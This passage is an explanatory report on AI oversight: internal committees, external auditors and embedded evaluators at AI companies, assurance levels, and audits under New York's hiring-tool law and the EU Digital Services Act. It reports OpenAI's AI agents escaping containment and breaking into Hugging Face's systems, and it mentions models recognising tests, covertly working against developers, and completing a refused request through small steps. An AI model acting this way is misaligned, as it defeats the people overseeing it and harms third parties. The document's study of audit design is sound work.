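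Legal requirements leave companies a lot of freedom over internal oversight. According to Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, as of January 2026 California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act required developers to review their own frameworks every year but did not provide for independent verification. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI goes further in one respect by requiring signatories to make someone responsible for assessing how well they manage systemic risk and to report the results to the board or an equivalent body. Gomez and colleagues point out that signatories can decide whether that person is an internal auditor.

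### Committees in government agencies and hospitals

Organisations that use AI need similar bodies, though they seldom have to guard against the theft of a frontier model. In memorandum M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), the US Office of Management and Budget told large federal agencies to each convene an AI governance board chaired by the agency's deputy head or an equivalent official.

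The memorandum sets minimum practices for "high-impact" AI, which includes systems whose output is a principal basis for decisions with legal or similarly significant effects on people. Agencies must test such a system before launch, assess its impact and monitor it in use. They must also train its operators, provide human oversight, offer a way to appeal and take account of feedback from users and the public. Agencies had until April 2026, a year after the memorandum, to comply. An agency that can't comply must stop using the system, unless its chief AI officer grants a written waiver.

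These rules give the governance board authority but not independence. The deputy head who chairs it is also responsible for the agency's results, so the board is part of management. The impact assessment adds a small check, because someone in the agency who did not work on the system must review it.

The memorandum also required agencies to publish compliance plans. These plans have the same weakness as the companies' safety frameworks. A plan can show that an agency has set up a board, but not whether the board has ever refused a system or how carefully officials justify waivers. To find out, a reviewer would need the board's minutes, the waivers and the monitoring results for systems that stayed in use.

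In September 2025, the Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), an industry group, published voluntary guidance for hospitals called *Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare*. It recommends a formal governance structure with technical expertise and members from areas such as clinical care, information technology, security and compliance. It also recommends that hospitals monitor AI tools after launch and regularly update their governing boards on results and possible harm. The guidance encourages hospitals to report safety problems confidentially so that others can learn from those reports.

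A hospital committee can check a model's settings against local patients, which the software company can't do. This matters because the best alert threshold for Epic's sepsis model varied widely between hospitals. Doctors and nurses on the committee would also know whether staff have begun to ignore the alerts. But the committee can only use this knowledge if the hospital collects the data, and hospitals with low margins were less likely to evaluate their models. Those hospitals would need money for an analyst as well as advice to set up a committee.

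### Can insiders review their own organisation?

Insiders have better access than outside reviewers, since a company may refuse to show an outsider its most sensitive work. They are also faster. If appeals against one type of flag suddenly rise, a member of the agency's standing committee can ask for the files the same day, whereas an outside auditor may not return until next year. Insiders can also get problems fixed, because the committee can have the release notes sent to the right people or, if it has the power, suspend the model.

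The main objection to internal committees and internal audit is their conflict of interest. People who review a system may hope for promotion from the manager who bought it. Formal independence does not solve this because, as Schuett acknowledges, senior managers often find informal ways to influence internal audit. Even an honest committee may see only what the first line chooses to show it, and may not realise that anything is missing.

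A direct reporting line to the board makes it harder for managers to suppress a finding. It works only if the board, rather than the managers under review, appoints the head of internal audit and controls that person's pay and budget. The auditors should also meet the board without managers present, and choose their own sample of cases instead of accepting one from the fraud unit.

Shared blind spots are harder to deal with, because they can arise without anyone being dishonest. Everyone at the agency may define success as finding improper claims, and so never ask how many honest people stop applying. Even committee members from five different departments could all share that view. Adding a claimants' representative would help, as would asking an investigator from another agency to recheck some decisions. The representative needs the same papers as everyone else and enough time to read them,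 or she will only make the committee look more diverse than it is.

Employees who do notice a problem also need a safe way to report it. In the framework that Stelling and colleagues assessed, Anthropic promised staff protection from retaliation, an anonymous channel for reporting breaches of its policy to the officer responsible for that policy, and a route to the board for reports about that officer. If only three people at the agency knew about the fault in the release notes, though, their manager could probably guess who made an anonymous report. Protection therefore has to cover how staff are treated afterwards, including in their next appraisal, as well as their anonymity.

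Finally, managers can ignore advice, as Sandra Palmen's superiors at the Dutch tax authority did when she wrote a memo warning them about the Eindhoven case. No rule required anyone to act on the memo or explain why not.

A simple version of that rule would give managers 30 days to accept each recommendation or reject it in writing, with a copy of every rejection going to the board. A written rejection would identify who accepted the risk, which would make it harder to blame a caseworker later. The rule can't guarantee a good decision, and the Dutch officials might have written a bad reason and continued anyway.

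The agency would also have to check whether managers carry out the advice they accept. Suppose the standing committee makes 20 recommendations in a year. Managers accept 14 (70%), reject four with reasons and don't answer two. Internal audit then finds that they have carried out only eight of the 14, or 40% of the original 20.

A higher figure is not necessarily better, because a committee that wants to avoid arguments can reach 100% by recommending only what managers already plan to do. Internal audit should therefore read the recommendations as well as count them, and compare them with the problems revealed by appeals and incidents. If a serious fault appears in the appeals but never in the committee's advice, the committee either missed it or didn't want to raise it.

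All these remedies work only if the board wants to know the truth. If the agency's board has already promised the minister large savings from the model, it has a reason to dismiss bad news, and internal audit has no higher body to report to.

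## External auditors: independence, access and confidence

If the benefits agency's board has a reason to dismiss bad news, someone outside the agency has to examine the model. That could be an accounting firm, a specialist company or a nonprofit research group. External auditors don't risk losing a promotion, but they may depend on the agency for money, records or permission to publish.

### The argument for outside audit

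The most detailed recent case for outside audit concerns frontier AI developers. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, reason roughly as follows:

1. A company gains from a favourable verdict on its own system, so others can't simply take its word.
2. Outsiders can't reach a reliable verdict from public information alone.
3. An independent auditor with access to non-public information can reach one, and can report it in a form that others may rely on.

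The conflict of interest exists even if everyone at the company is honest. Managers with a launch date may press safety staff to narrow their tests or sign off early. A company also loses if its system causes a disaster, which gives it some reason to want the truth. But that reason is weaker when other people bear the harm. For example, a benefits agency loses little when its system wrongly flags a claimant, who may go without money for weeks.

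Public information is sometimes enough to find a fault. ProPublica challenged COMPAS from outside the company that made it, and Brundage and colleagues accept that tests without special access have value. But such tests can rarely show that a system has no serious fault. They also can't cover models that a company uses only internally, or safeguards whose details would help an attacker.

The most doubtful claim about auditors is that their verdicts are reliable. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how humans could lose control of AI, told NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* that it is very hard to make test results informative beyond the settings tested. This is harder still because some models can recognise a test. But government institutes in the UK and US have found problems before release that developers then fixed, so an auditor can help find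 faults even if it cannot certify that none remain.

*Frontier AI Auditing* has several authors who work for organisations that carry out such assessments, including METR, Apollo Research and Transluce. They would benefit if audits became more common, which is a reason to check their argument carefully but not to dismiss it.

### Independence and access

An auditor's independence depends on who pays for the audit, who chooses the auditor and its staff, who sets the scope, and who controls publication. The auditor's access may be limited to a system's outputs, or may also include the model's internal workings, the organisation's records and its staff.

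Suppose two auditors examine the invented agency's fraud model. A consultancy can read every log and interview any caseworker, but the agency head pays its fee and must approve its report. A foundation funds the other auditor, a university group that can publish whatever it likes but sees only annual statistics and letters that claimants have shared.

The public learns of a serious fault only if the auditor finds it and then reports it:

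| Auditor | Chance of finding the fault | Chance of publishing it once found | Chance that the public learns of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 90% | 40% | 36% |
| University group | 30% | 100% | 30% |
| University group with the consultancy's access | 90% | 100% | 90% |

These invented figures also determine how reassuring a clean report should be. Suppose one in five such agencies has a serious fault, and no auditor raises false alarms. A clean report from the consultancy lowers the chance of a serious fault only from 20% to about 14%, and one from the university group lowers it to about 15%. A clean report from an auditor with both access and independence lowers it to about 2%.

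An organisation may give the most access to the auditor it thinks least likely to embarrass it. Anthropic's agreement with the consulting firm Accenture shows that an auditor can have extensive access but limited independence. In September 2026, Anthropic announced that staff from Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, would work inside Anthropic to test its safeguards and its models' behaviour. According to NPR, they will have employee-like access. But CNBC (2026) reports that Anthropic will pay for the work directly, and Accenture also has a separate business arrangement to promote Anthropic's tools to other companies. Anthropic said that the work was urgent and that there was no settled system for funding it. In the long term, it wants the money to come from pooled or government sources.

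Accenture's evaluators won't necessarily be lenient, but if they find nothing wrong, outsiders can't easily tell whether the system is safe or the evaluators favored a valued client.

SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests what AI models can do in biology, published the conditions of its work on OpenAI's Astra model under AEF-1, a voluntary standard for evaluators. According to the standard, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 business days. OpenAI had agreed to five, and SecureBio got four. SecureBio could disclose that it had too little time, but it still had to test less than it wanted.

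An auditor can refuse payment from AI companies and still not be fully independent of them. METR, a nonprofit that studies the risk of losing control of AI, says it takes no payment from AI companies, but it has disclosed that it benefits from access to unreleased models and free use of the companies' products. These benefits give it a reason to stay on good terms with the companies. It also shares a research centre with some AI company staff, and some of its people have close personal relationships with them. Robin Bloomfield, a specialist in system safety, told NPR that people with the necessary expertise will probably have had some contact with the companies. Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors disclose financial ties and observe a cooling-off period when they move to or from the industry.

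### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) that indicate how much confidence an audit can support. The paper's cost estimates below are very rough, and its readiness dates are forecasts from January 2026.

| Level | What auditors examine | What they take on trust | When it is feasible | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | One system over weeks or a few months: outputs from several versions, a few internal documents, key staff | Most of what the company tells them | Now | $300,000 to $600,000 |
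| AAL-2, moderate | One or more systems and company practice over months: some model internals, samples of logs, decision records, staff from several departments | That the samples are representative and nobody is actively deceiving them | Early to mid-2026, with investment | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | Any system, process or decision over several years, with full access to models and continuous monitoring | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Possibly early 2027, with significant investment | Several million dollars a year |
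| AAL-4, very high | Everything, continuously, including computer hardware and surprise inspections by several separate teams | That nobody has an entirely new way to evade the checks | Possibly late 2027, with significant investment | Several million dollars a year |

At AAL-1, auditors can run standard tests for dangerous abilities, such as writing working code for a cyberattack, and notice obvious conflicts between a company's policies and its other documents. They are likely to miss deliberate concealment and abilities that take skill to draw out of the model. Brundage and colleagues count METR's review of an Anthropic report on sabotage risk from its models among the first audits at this level.

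AAL-2 auditors rely less on what the company tells them. They repeat some of its tests to see whether staff ran them as described, and check that the model they are examining is the one customers use. They can catch carelessness and selective reporting of favourable results, but not a well-hidden project outside their sample.

AAL-3 is meant to catch most concealment. Auditors would see major decisions as the company makes them and account for its computing power, so that it couldn't easily train a large model in secret. AAL-4 is for cases where a company or country has strong reasons to cheat, such as an agreement between the US and China on AI safety. Auditors would test samples of hardware for tampering and offer rewards to employees who report hidden computing power. The paper recommends AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers.

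The same logic applies to the benefits agency, although it is not a frontier developer. Its data team made six threshold changes with only one signed form. An auditor working roughly at AAL-1 would ask the team whether it followed the procedure and might accept the answer. One at AAL-2 would sample the logs and probably find that forms were missing. One at AAL-3 would see each change when it happened. Only an auditor at AAL-4 would be prepared for the team to falsify the logs.

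An audit can also be right about the part it examined and wrong about the organisation. Brundage and colleagues call this an abstraction error and describe four ways it happens:

- Auditors examine the public product and miss an internal tool with wider permissions.
- The company changes a filter or connects a new tool after the test, so the audited version no longer matches the one in use.
- Each component is safe alone, but the combination is not. A model that refuses a harmful request in a chat may still help to fulfil it when software links many small steps together.
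- The public product is secure, but a thief could steal the model itself from a poorly guarded internal system.

For this reason, the paper recommends that auditors examine the whole company. But its list of risks omits some of a deployer's main concerns, such as the gradual loss of skills as people rely on AI, and the paper does not discuss audits of organisations that only use other companies' models. An auditor who followed the framework could examine a model's maker thoroughly without checking whether the agency's caseworkers can still recognise a suspicious claim. The agency would have to write its own criteria for that check.

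The levels also combine access and independence on one scale, though an auditor may have much of one and little of the other. AAL-3 requires that someone other than the audited company pay the auditors, so Accenture could not meet that condition while Anthropic pays it, however much access its evaluators have. An auditor should therefore report its access and independence separately, alongside any overall level.

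### The comparison with credit rating agencies

Some proponents of external audits want a market of licensed auditors. Under a proposal from Fathom, a policy nonprofit, a government would set safety standards and license independent verification organisations to test whether AI developers meet them. Developers who chose to take part would get some protection from legal liability.

Scholl, in *Don't let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, compares AI verifiers to the credit rating agencies that contributed to the 2008 financial crisis. Banks bundled loans together and paid the agencies to rate the bundles. If an analyst refused to give the top rating, the bank could take its business to a more compliant agency. The government had certified the agencies, but any penalty for an inaccurate rating came years later and was too small to threaten them. Scholl expects AI verifiers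 to behave similarly, applying the minimum standard as quickly and cheaply as possible.

Letting developers choose among auditors is a problem even if every auditor is honest. Suppose each of three auditors would catch an unsafe system 80% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. An unsafe system would pass 20% of the time if the developer had to accept a single auditor's verdict, but about 49% of the time (1 − 0.8³) if the developer could try all three and publish only the most favourable verdict.

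Andrew Freedman, Fathom's chief executive, told CNBC that government oversight is necessary because evaluators might otherwise "start rubber-stamping stuff" to keep their clients, the AI companies, happy. Under Fathom's plan, verifiers that failed to ensure the government's standards were met could lose their licences.

Scholl replies that the threat may not be credible. Governments have avoided putting large accounting firms out of business because so few would be left, and the accountants of the failed cryptocurrency exchange FTX faced a fine of just $745,000. With AI, the worst harms may also be rare, so a careless verifier could approve unsafe systems for years before an accident revealed the problem. Until then, its record would look as good as a careful verifier's.

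The comparison is convincing for a market in which developers choose and pay their verifiers. It is less convincing against all outside audit, since it doesn't apply in the same way to nonprofits that refuse the companies' money. A public body could also assign auditors at random. Scholl objects that this would destroy the competition that is supposed to make verifiers better at testing. But the public body could plant known faults in test systems, as airports plant images of weapons in baggage scans, and give more work to the auditors who found the most. Auditors would then compete at finding faults instead of pleasing clients. This is untested, and auditors good at finding planted faults might still miss new ones.

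Brundage and colleagues suggest less drastic safeguards, including standard contracts that prevent companies from shopping for a favourable auditor and a body that audits the auditors. They also want new ways to pay for audits. California adopted a framework for licensed verifiers in September 2026, so lawmakers there will have to decide which of these safeguards to use.

### METR's investigation at OpenAI

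In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents escaped containment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for AI developers. OpenAI then allowed two employees of the nonprofit METR and a researcher from another nonprofit to examine internal records of the incident. METR said it accepted no payment from OpenAI for the work.

The investigators published their findings in August. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), OpenAI first gave them two days on site and later invited them back twice, for a total of six days. They had so much material that they had to hand much of the analysis to AI agents, which their report described as having "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers". One investigator, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the agents' results were often wrong, overconfident or missing key details.

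He also said that researchers lack good ways to understand what groups of AI agents are doing and aiming at when they work together. More days on site would have helped with the volume of records but would not have solved this scientific problem. The investigators' conclusions about the agents' collective aims therefore deserve less confidence than a similar finding about a single person with a clear motive.

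The public still learned more from the investigation than it would have from an internal report. Tomek Korbak, OpenAI's main technical contact for METR, credits the outside investigators with revealing the scale of the incident. Investigators also have a specific failure to explain after an incident, while auditors working before one have to guess where to look. The weakness of this investigation was that OpenAI decided whether the investigators could return.

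### Pledges and the White House accord

Anthropic and OpenAI both promised more lasting arrangements in September 2026. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to embed independent evaluators, who would work inside the company for a period. On 12 September, Sam Altman said OpenAI would do the same and promised "employee-like access".

On 29 September, President Trump presented a voluntary accord at the White House. Executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and NVIDIA signed it. The one-page document commits the companies to monitor their systems' abilities and behaviour, and to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" on their safety practices. Trump called it "morally binding", but it created no government regulation.

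CNBC reports that the companies' promises left open who should pay the evaluators, what they could see and who they would report to. A company could therefore plausibly keep its promise by hiring either the consultancy or the university group in the agency example.

Evaluators' capacity is another constraint. METR has fewer than 50 full-time staff, although it announced in August that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, compared with $13.6 million in contributions in all of 2024.

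### The dismissals at OpenAI

Around the start of October, OpenAI dismissed safety researchers Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Two of them had helped investigate the Hugging Face incident.

The researchers say that the official reasons were a pretext. In a post reproduced in The Indian Express's *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. He added that talking to METR was his job. Balesni says he was told that he spoke too much to outside safety organisations, and he denies sharing the company's intellectual property. All three warned that their dismissal would discourage former colleagues from raising concerns.

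OpenAI denies this account. In a statement on X, quoted in KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), it said the three had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information. According to thezvi's blog post *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, the company also said the misconduct went beyond sharing information with an outside firm, and that it had fired nobody for raising safety concerns. OpenAI said it remained committed to outside evaluators and agreed with the recommendations in the researchers' open letter.

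The public evidence doesn't show which account is right, because OpenAI has not published the details of what it says the researchers did. Either way, staff who don't know what they are allowed to share may avoid auditors altogether, and the auditors can't know what those employees would have told them. Clear written rules on what staff may share would protect both the company's secrets and the people who speak to auditors.

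### OpenAI's first embedded assessors

On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with four outside organisations in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The terms differ considerably:

| Assessor | What it will assess | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months; OpenAI approves which staff they may interview |
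| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from rewards | One training run at first; a broader assessment of monitoring awaits agreement on its scope |
| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own tests for problems such as deception | Six weeks; no public results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

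Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the most detailed account of the conditions an external auditor works under. OpenAI will not pay Transluce, but will cover computing costs and provide devices and workspace. OpenAI must approve each member of Transluce's embedded team and can refuse requests for further access. Transluce will publish a list of what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's.

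Critics think OpenAI has broken Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that the assessors have very narrow access and that none of them can read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee who is not on the approved list approaches Apollo's team, the team has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Korbak called the September promise "an awkward overpromise".

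The approved list seriously limits the auditor, because managers may not choose the employee who knows about a problem. At the benefits agency, an auditor who could speak only to people picked by the fraud unit might never meet the caseworker who had noticed that flags about second jobs were often wrong.

OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for embedded assessments and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors. Assessors can ask to speak to people who are not on the interview list. OpenAI also has reason to be cautious about security, since a leak could help someone steal or misuse a model. That risk justifies secure devices and confidentiality agreements more easily than it justifies letting managers choose whom assessors interview.

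In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage and colleagues found that most outside evaluators could only send inputs to a model and read its outputs. The pilots improve on that. Apollo had four months with access to unreleased models and training data, which comes close to the technical side of AAL-2. But AAL-2 also covers how the company makes decisions, and thezvi points out in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that none of the four assessors is checking whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments.

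The pilots also differ in how independent the assessors are. According to thezvi, The Information reported that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. Goodfire's work for OpenAI's researchers may improve safety, but it looks more like specialist help than an audit for outsiders. Transluce's six weeks begin in early December, so its report is unlikely to appear before 2027.

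### Who controls publication

An auditor may find a problem that the company does not want to make public. A columnist in the Financial Express reports that Amodei wants evaluators to publish their key findings without the company's editorial control, and that OpenAI has also called for editorial independence. The dispute is about when, as an exception, a company may control what evaluators publish.

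Apollo's agreement lets OpenAI ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the missing evidence affects its conclusions. It can't publish something it learned in a conversation with an OpenAI employee unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can report the refusal.

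That rule protects OpenAI from rumours, and an auditor should look for evidence beyond one person's word anyway. But it also gives the company a say over evidence that only its employees can provide. The right to report a refusal partly remedies this, since readers would know that something was missing, though not how serious it was.

Transluce controls the wording of its report, but OpenAI can ask it to remove intellectual property and other non-public information. The agreement also prevents Transluce from publishing any results about internal-only models. The public can't test these models itself, so the audit gives outsiders almost no new assurance about them. The Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full version. That gives the committee the information it needs to act as a forum, in Bovens's terms, but the public has to trust the committee.

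The Financial Express columnist suggests letting a company correct facts without giving it editorial control. The company could challenge errors, provide more evidence and identify details that would help an attacker, but an independent reviewer with security expertise would decide what to withhold. The published version would still include the auditor's conclusion, the reasons for any deletions and a note of any important disagreement. This seems better than either company control or full disclosure, provided the company doesn't appoint the reviewer.

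### Terms for the agency's auditor

The invented agency has fewer secrets to protect than OpenAI, so it can offer an external auditor better terms. Board members from outside the agency should choose the auditor, rather than the agency head or the fraud unit. If the auditor served a single four-year term for a fixed fee, it would have no renewal to lose by publishing bad news. The disadvantage is that every four years a new auditor would have to learn how the agency works.

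The auditor should choose its own sample of claims and be able to speak privately to any caseworker. It should also be free to widen the scope if, for example, the flags are accurate but claimants can't reach anyone who can correct a mistake. The agency could have two weeks to point out factual errors and ask the auditor to remove personal data or details that would help people commit fraud. If the agency refused to provide a record without a good reason, the auditor should draw an unfavourable conclusion, as Brundage and colleagues recommend on the model of financial auditing.

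The vendor holds some of the most important evidence, including its test results and its list of known faults. The agency needs to secure the auditor's access to that evidence in the purchase contract, before the agency depends on the model. Without that clause, the auditor can still examine the agency's logs and test its caseworkers, but it will have to take the vendor's results on trust and say so in its report.

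## Audits required by law, public auditors and incident records

An organisation that invites an auditor, as OpenAI did, can choose not to invite one again. A law can remove that choice, but it must also specify who picks the auditor, what the auditor measures and who reads the result. New York City's Local Law 144, which covers hiring software, and the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), which covers large online platforms, have been in force long enough to show how much these details matter.

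### What New York City's hiring audits measure

New York City's Local Law 144, which took effect in July 2023, was the first law in the world to require bias audits of commercial algorithmic systems, according to Wright and colleagues' *Null Compliance* (2024). Employers that use certain automated tools to hire or promote people must have an independent auditor test the tools every year, publish a summary of the results, and tell candidates about the tools.

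*Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the main measure, the impact ratio, with a tool that screens 100 men and 100 women and advances 50 of the men and 40 of the women. The auditor divides each group's selection rate by the highest group's rate, which gives the women an impact ratio of 0.4 ÷ 0.5 = 0.8. If a tool gives scores instead, the auditor replaces the selection rate with the share of each group that scores above the median.

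US regulators generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of unequal impact, a rule of thumb called the four-fifths rule. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer could publish a ratio of 0.3 and still comply with it, although the employer might be breaking other laws.

The audits cover sex and race or ethnicity, but not age, disability or pregnancy. They also don't measure whether the tool's results are correct. If the invented benefits agency received 20,000 claims from each of two groups and its model flagged 2,000 in each, the impact ratio would be 1, which means the groups were flagged at equal rates. But if 600 of the flagged claims in the first group and 200 in the second were improper, 1,400 people with proper claims would face an investigation in the first group and 1,800 in the second.

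Missing data can make even the impact ratio unreliable. Gerchick and colleagues examined 116 audits, and 83% of them lacked the sex or race of some applicants. Say a tool advances 45 of 100 women and half of the men, so the women's impact ratio is 0.9. Another 50 applicants did not give their sex. The two extreme possibilities are:

- All 50 are women whom the tool rejected. The women's selection rate is then 45 ÷ 150 = 30%, and the ratio is 0.6.
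- All 50 are women whom the tool advanced. The rate is then 95 ÷ 150 = 63%, and the ratio is 1.27.

When Gerchick and colleagues calculated ranges like this, 70% of the impact ratios could have been below 0.8. They acknowledge that the missing applicants are unlikely to all belong to one group. If those applicants had the same mix of groups as the rest, 28% of the ratios would be below 0.8.

The law also lets auditors decide how to get access to the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it, as *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out. They can pool data from several employers, so an employer may publish an audit that includes few or none of its own applicants. When there isn't enough real data, they can use test data. In at least one case, the test data were scores from a random number generator, which would be similar for every group regardless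 of how the real tool scored them.

Auditors calculated ratios differently. A group's rate divided by the highest group's rate can't exceed 1, but 54% of the audits contained at least one ratio that did, generally because auditors disagreed about which groups could serve as the comparison.

Still, in 53% of the audits, at least one group had an unfavourable impact ratio (below 0.8). A regulator or job applicant could ask the employer to explain such a ratio, but only if they could find it.

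### Why silence does not prove a violation

In the law's first months, 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers for audits and notices, and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. Some employers had no relevant vacancies, but the results were similar among the 267 that had open jobs in the city, with 14 audit reports and 12 notices, according to Consumer Reports' *New Research*.

These figures don't show that 95% of employers broke the law. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule other conclusions, so two employers could use the same software and only one of them need an audit. Some employers may not have used such a tool, and others may have sent their notices by email.

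*Null Compliance* uses the term "null compliance" when outsiders can count the employers that comply but can't tell whether the others are breaking the law. This happens because the law lets employers decide for themselves whether it applies to them and doesn't require them to publish their reasons.

Employers also have a financial reason to avoid an audit. The maximum fine is $1,500 a day for each violation, or $547,500 a year for a single continuing violation. A discrimination case could cost much more, and a published audit might help someone bring one.

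By November 2024, after more than a year of searching, Gerchick and colleagues had found audits for only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies. According to an industry report, over 98% of those companies use applicant tracking software, though the law wouldn't cover all of that software. The researchers could find 2024 successors for only 13 of the 25 audit reports from 2023. Some employers or auditors had posted the new audit at the same web address as the old one, erasing the earlier results. A public register that keeps every version would solve this problem cheaply, and Gerchick and colleagues recommend one.

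### The Comptroller checks the enforcer

New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law, mainly by responding to complaints. In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, called this enforcement "ineffective". DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises the findings for the law firm's clients.

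The department had reviewed 32 companies' published audits and found one case of non-compliance, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential cases in the same audits. Department staff had not used their own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office.

The auditors also made test calls to the city's 311 hotline with questions about hiring tools, and three-quarters of the calls never reached the department. A low number of complaints was therefore poor evidence that employers were following the law. Even a working hotline would have limited value, because rejected applicants can rarely tell whether software influenced the decision or how much weight the employer gave it.

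The 17 cases are potential violations. All 32 companies had published something, and the comparison provides no evidence about employers that published no audit. But it shows that the department could miss problems in documents it already had. The department accepted most of the Comptroller's recommendations, and agreed to interview employers and ask for demonstrations of their tools where appropriate.

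### Yearly audits of online platforms

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) applies to more than AI, but many of its duties concern the algorithms that recommend posts, target advertising and moderate content. Article 37 requires platforms and search engines with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU to hire an independent auditor at least once a year. The auditor must recommend improvements wherever its opinion is not positive (DSA Observatory, *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits*, 2025). The platform then publishes a report on how it responded.

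The first 19 sets of audits appeared in late 2024. Compact's *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act* compares them with the second round, using an analysis by KPMG, which audits some of the platforms.

| Conclusion on each obligation | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | 72% | 79% |
| Positive with comments | 17% | 15% |
| Negative | 11% | 6% |

The overall verdicts look much worse. Of the 21 services with reports in the second round, 19 received a negative overall opinion, because a single negative conclusion makes the whole opinion negative. Google reports that its auditor, EY, found its five services compliant with 331 of 352 obligations (94%), yet all five received negative overall opinions. A reader who wants to compare platforms has to look at the individual obligations.

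Auditors reached negative conclusions most often on Article 16(5), which requires a platform to promptly tell someone who reported illegal content what it decided and how to contest the decision. According to KPMG, 43% of the 2024/2025 reports had a negative conclusion on this obligation. The audits thus detected a problem with people's ability to challenge decisions, close to the institutional effect at the benefits agency when its help desk could no longer correct errors.

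### Checking the paperwork or the algorithm

The audits are weaker at checking whether a platform's algorithms do what the company says. In *Beyond the Checkbox*, Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues (2026) examined the first audits of YouTube, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok. The auditors mostly worked as they would in a financial audit. They read documents, watched procedures, questioned managers, sought confirmation from third parties and repeated some procedures themselves.

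Those methods suit an approval process that works the same way every day. A recommendation algorithm responds to each user and keeps changing, so an audit's findings may not hold a month later. The platform's explanations may also be wrong. Solarova and colleagues cite research in which TikTok gave the reason "You commented on similar videos" for 34% of the videos it showed to accounts that had never commented on anything. An auditor who checked only that every video had an explanation would have missed the error.

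Solarova and colleagues propose that auditors also simulate users. For example, auditors could create accounts that behave like teenagers and check whether the advertisements match the simulated teenagers' apparent interests, which could reveal illegal profiling. The agency's planted files are similar, but they test the caseworkers instead of the software. Simulated accounts have limits too, because small choices such as session length can change the result.

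Auditors had even less basis for assessing systemic risks, such as threats to elections or public health. Albert (2025), in *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?*, read all 19 first-round reports and found that auditors mostly checked whether the platform had a documented process. The law requires platforms to do a new risk assessment before launching a feature likely to have a critical impact. At least three auditors recommended clearer policies on when to do this, but did not say whether any particular launch should have prompted an assessment.

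This caution is partly understandable, since the law doesn't define a critical impact and no benchmarks existed. But it leaves platforms to write much of the standard that auditors apply to them.

### X replaces its auditor

In the first round, X's auditor, FTI Consulting, was the only one to conclude that a platform had failed in its duties on systemic risk. X told FTI that it had assessed data-related risks separately, but did not produce the assessment. X's policy was to leave borderline posts up but show them to fewer people. FTI also criticised X for treating this policy purely as a safeguard, when it might create risks as well.

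X did not carry out FTI's recommendations on these duties. The European Commission was already investigating X, and the company argued that the law was uncertain and that the Commission might disagree with FTI. X then hired a different auditor, BDO, which gave no opinion on the obligations under investigation.

BDO was following guidance from an industry group that also includes EY, Deloitte and KPMG. In the first round, members of the group had withheld opinions on systemic risk for AliExpress, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok. The official reason is that the Commission may have evidence the auditor hasn't seen. Albert suspects that auditors also fear legal trouble if the Commission later contradicts them, and objects that they are withdrawing where scrutiny matters most. An auditor could avoid much of the conflict by publishing the facts it found and leaving the legal conclusion to the Commission.

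X's change of auditor is troubling because the company chose both the timing and the replacement. Changing auditors isn't suspicious in itself, and other EU audit rules require regular rotation to protect independence. The change may also have improved the statistics. The three shares in the table add up to 100%, so they apparently leave out obligations on which the auditor gave no opinion. A negative conclusion can therefore drop out of the figures if a new auditor gives no opinion on that obligation, even if the platform hasn't improved.

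A critical auditor who stays may not achieve much more without the regulator's help. *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) reports that in the latest round FTI rated Pornhub non-compliant on protecting children for the second year in a row. Pornhub had again refused to introduce age verification across its site, saying it would push people to less safe sites and put adult users' privacy at risk. The audit made the disagreement public, but only the Commission can force Pornhub to change. The Commission fined X €120 million in December 2025, but for transparency failures, not for the failures in its risk duties that FTI had criticised.

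### Newer duties in Europe and the United States

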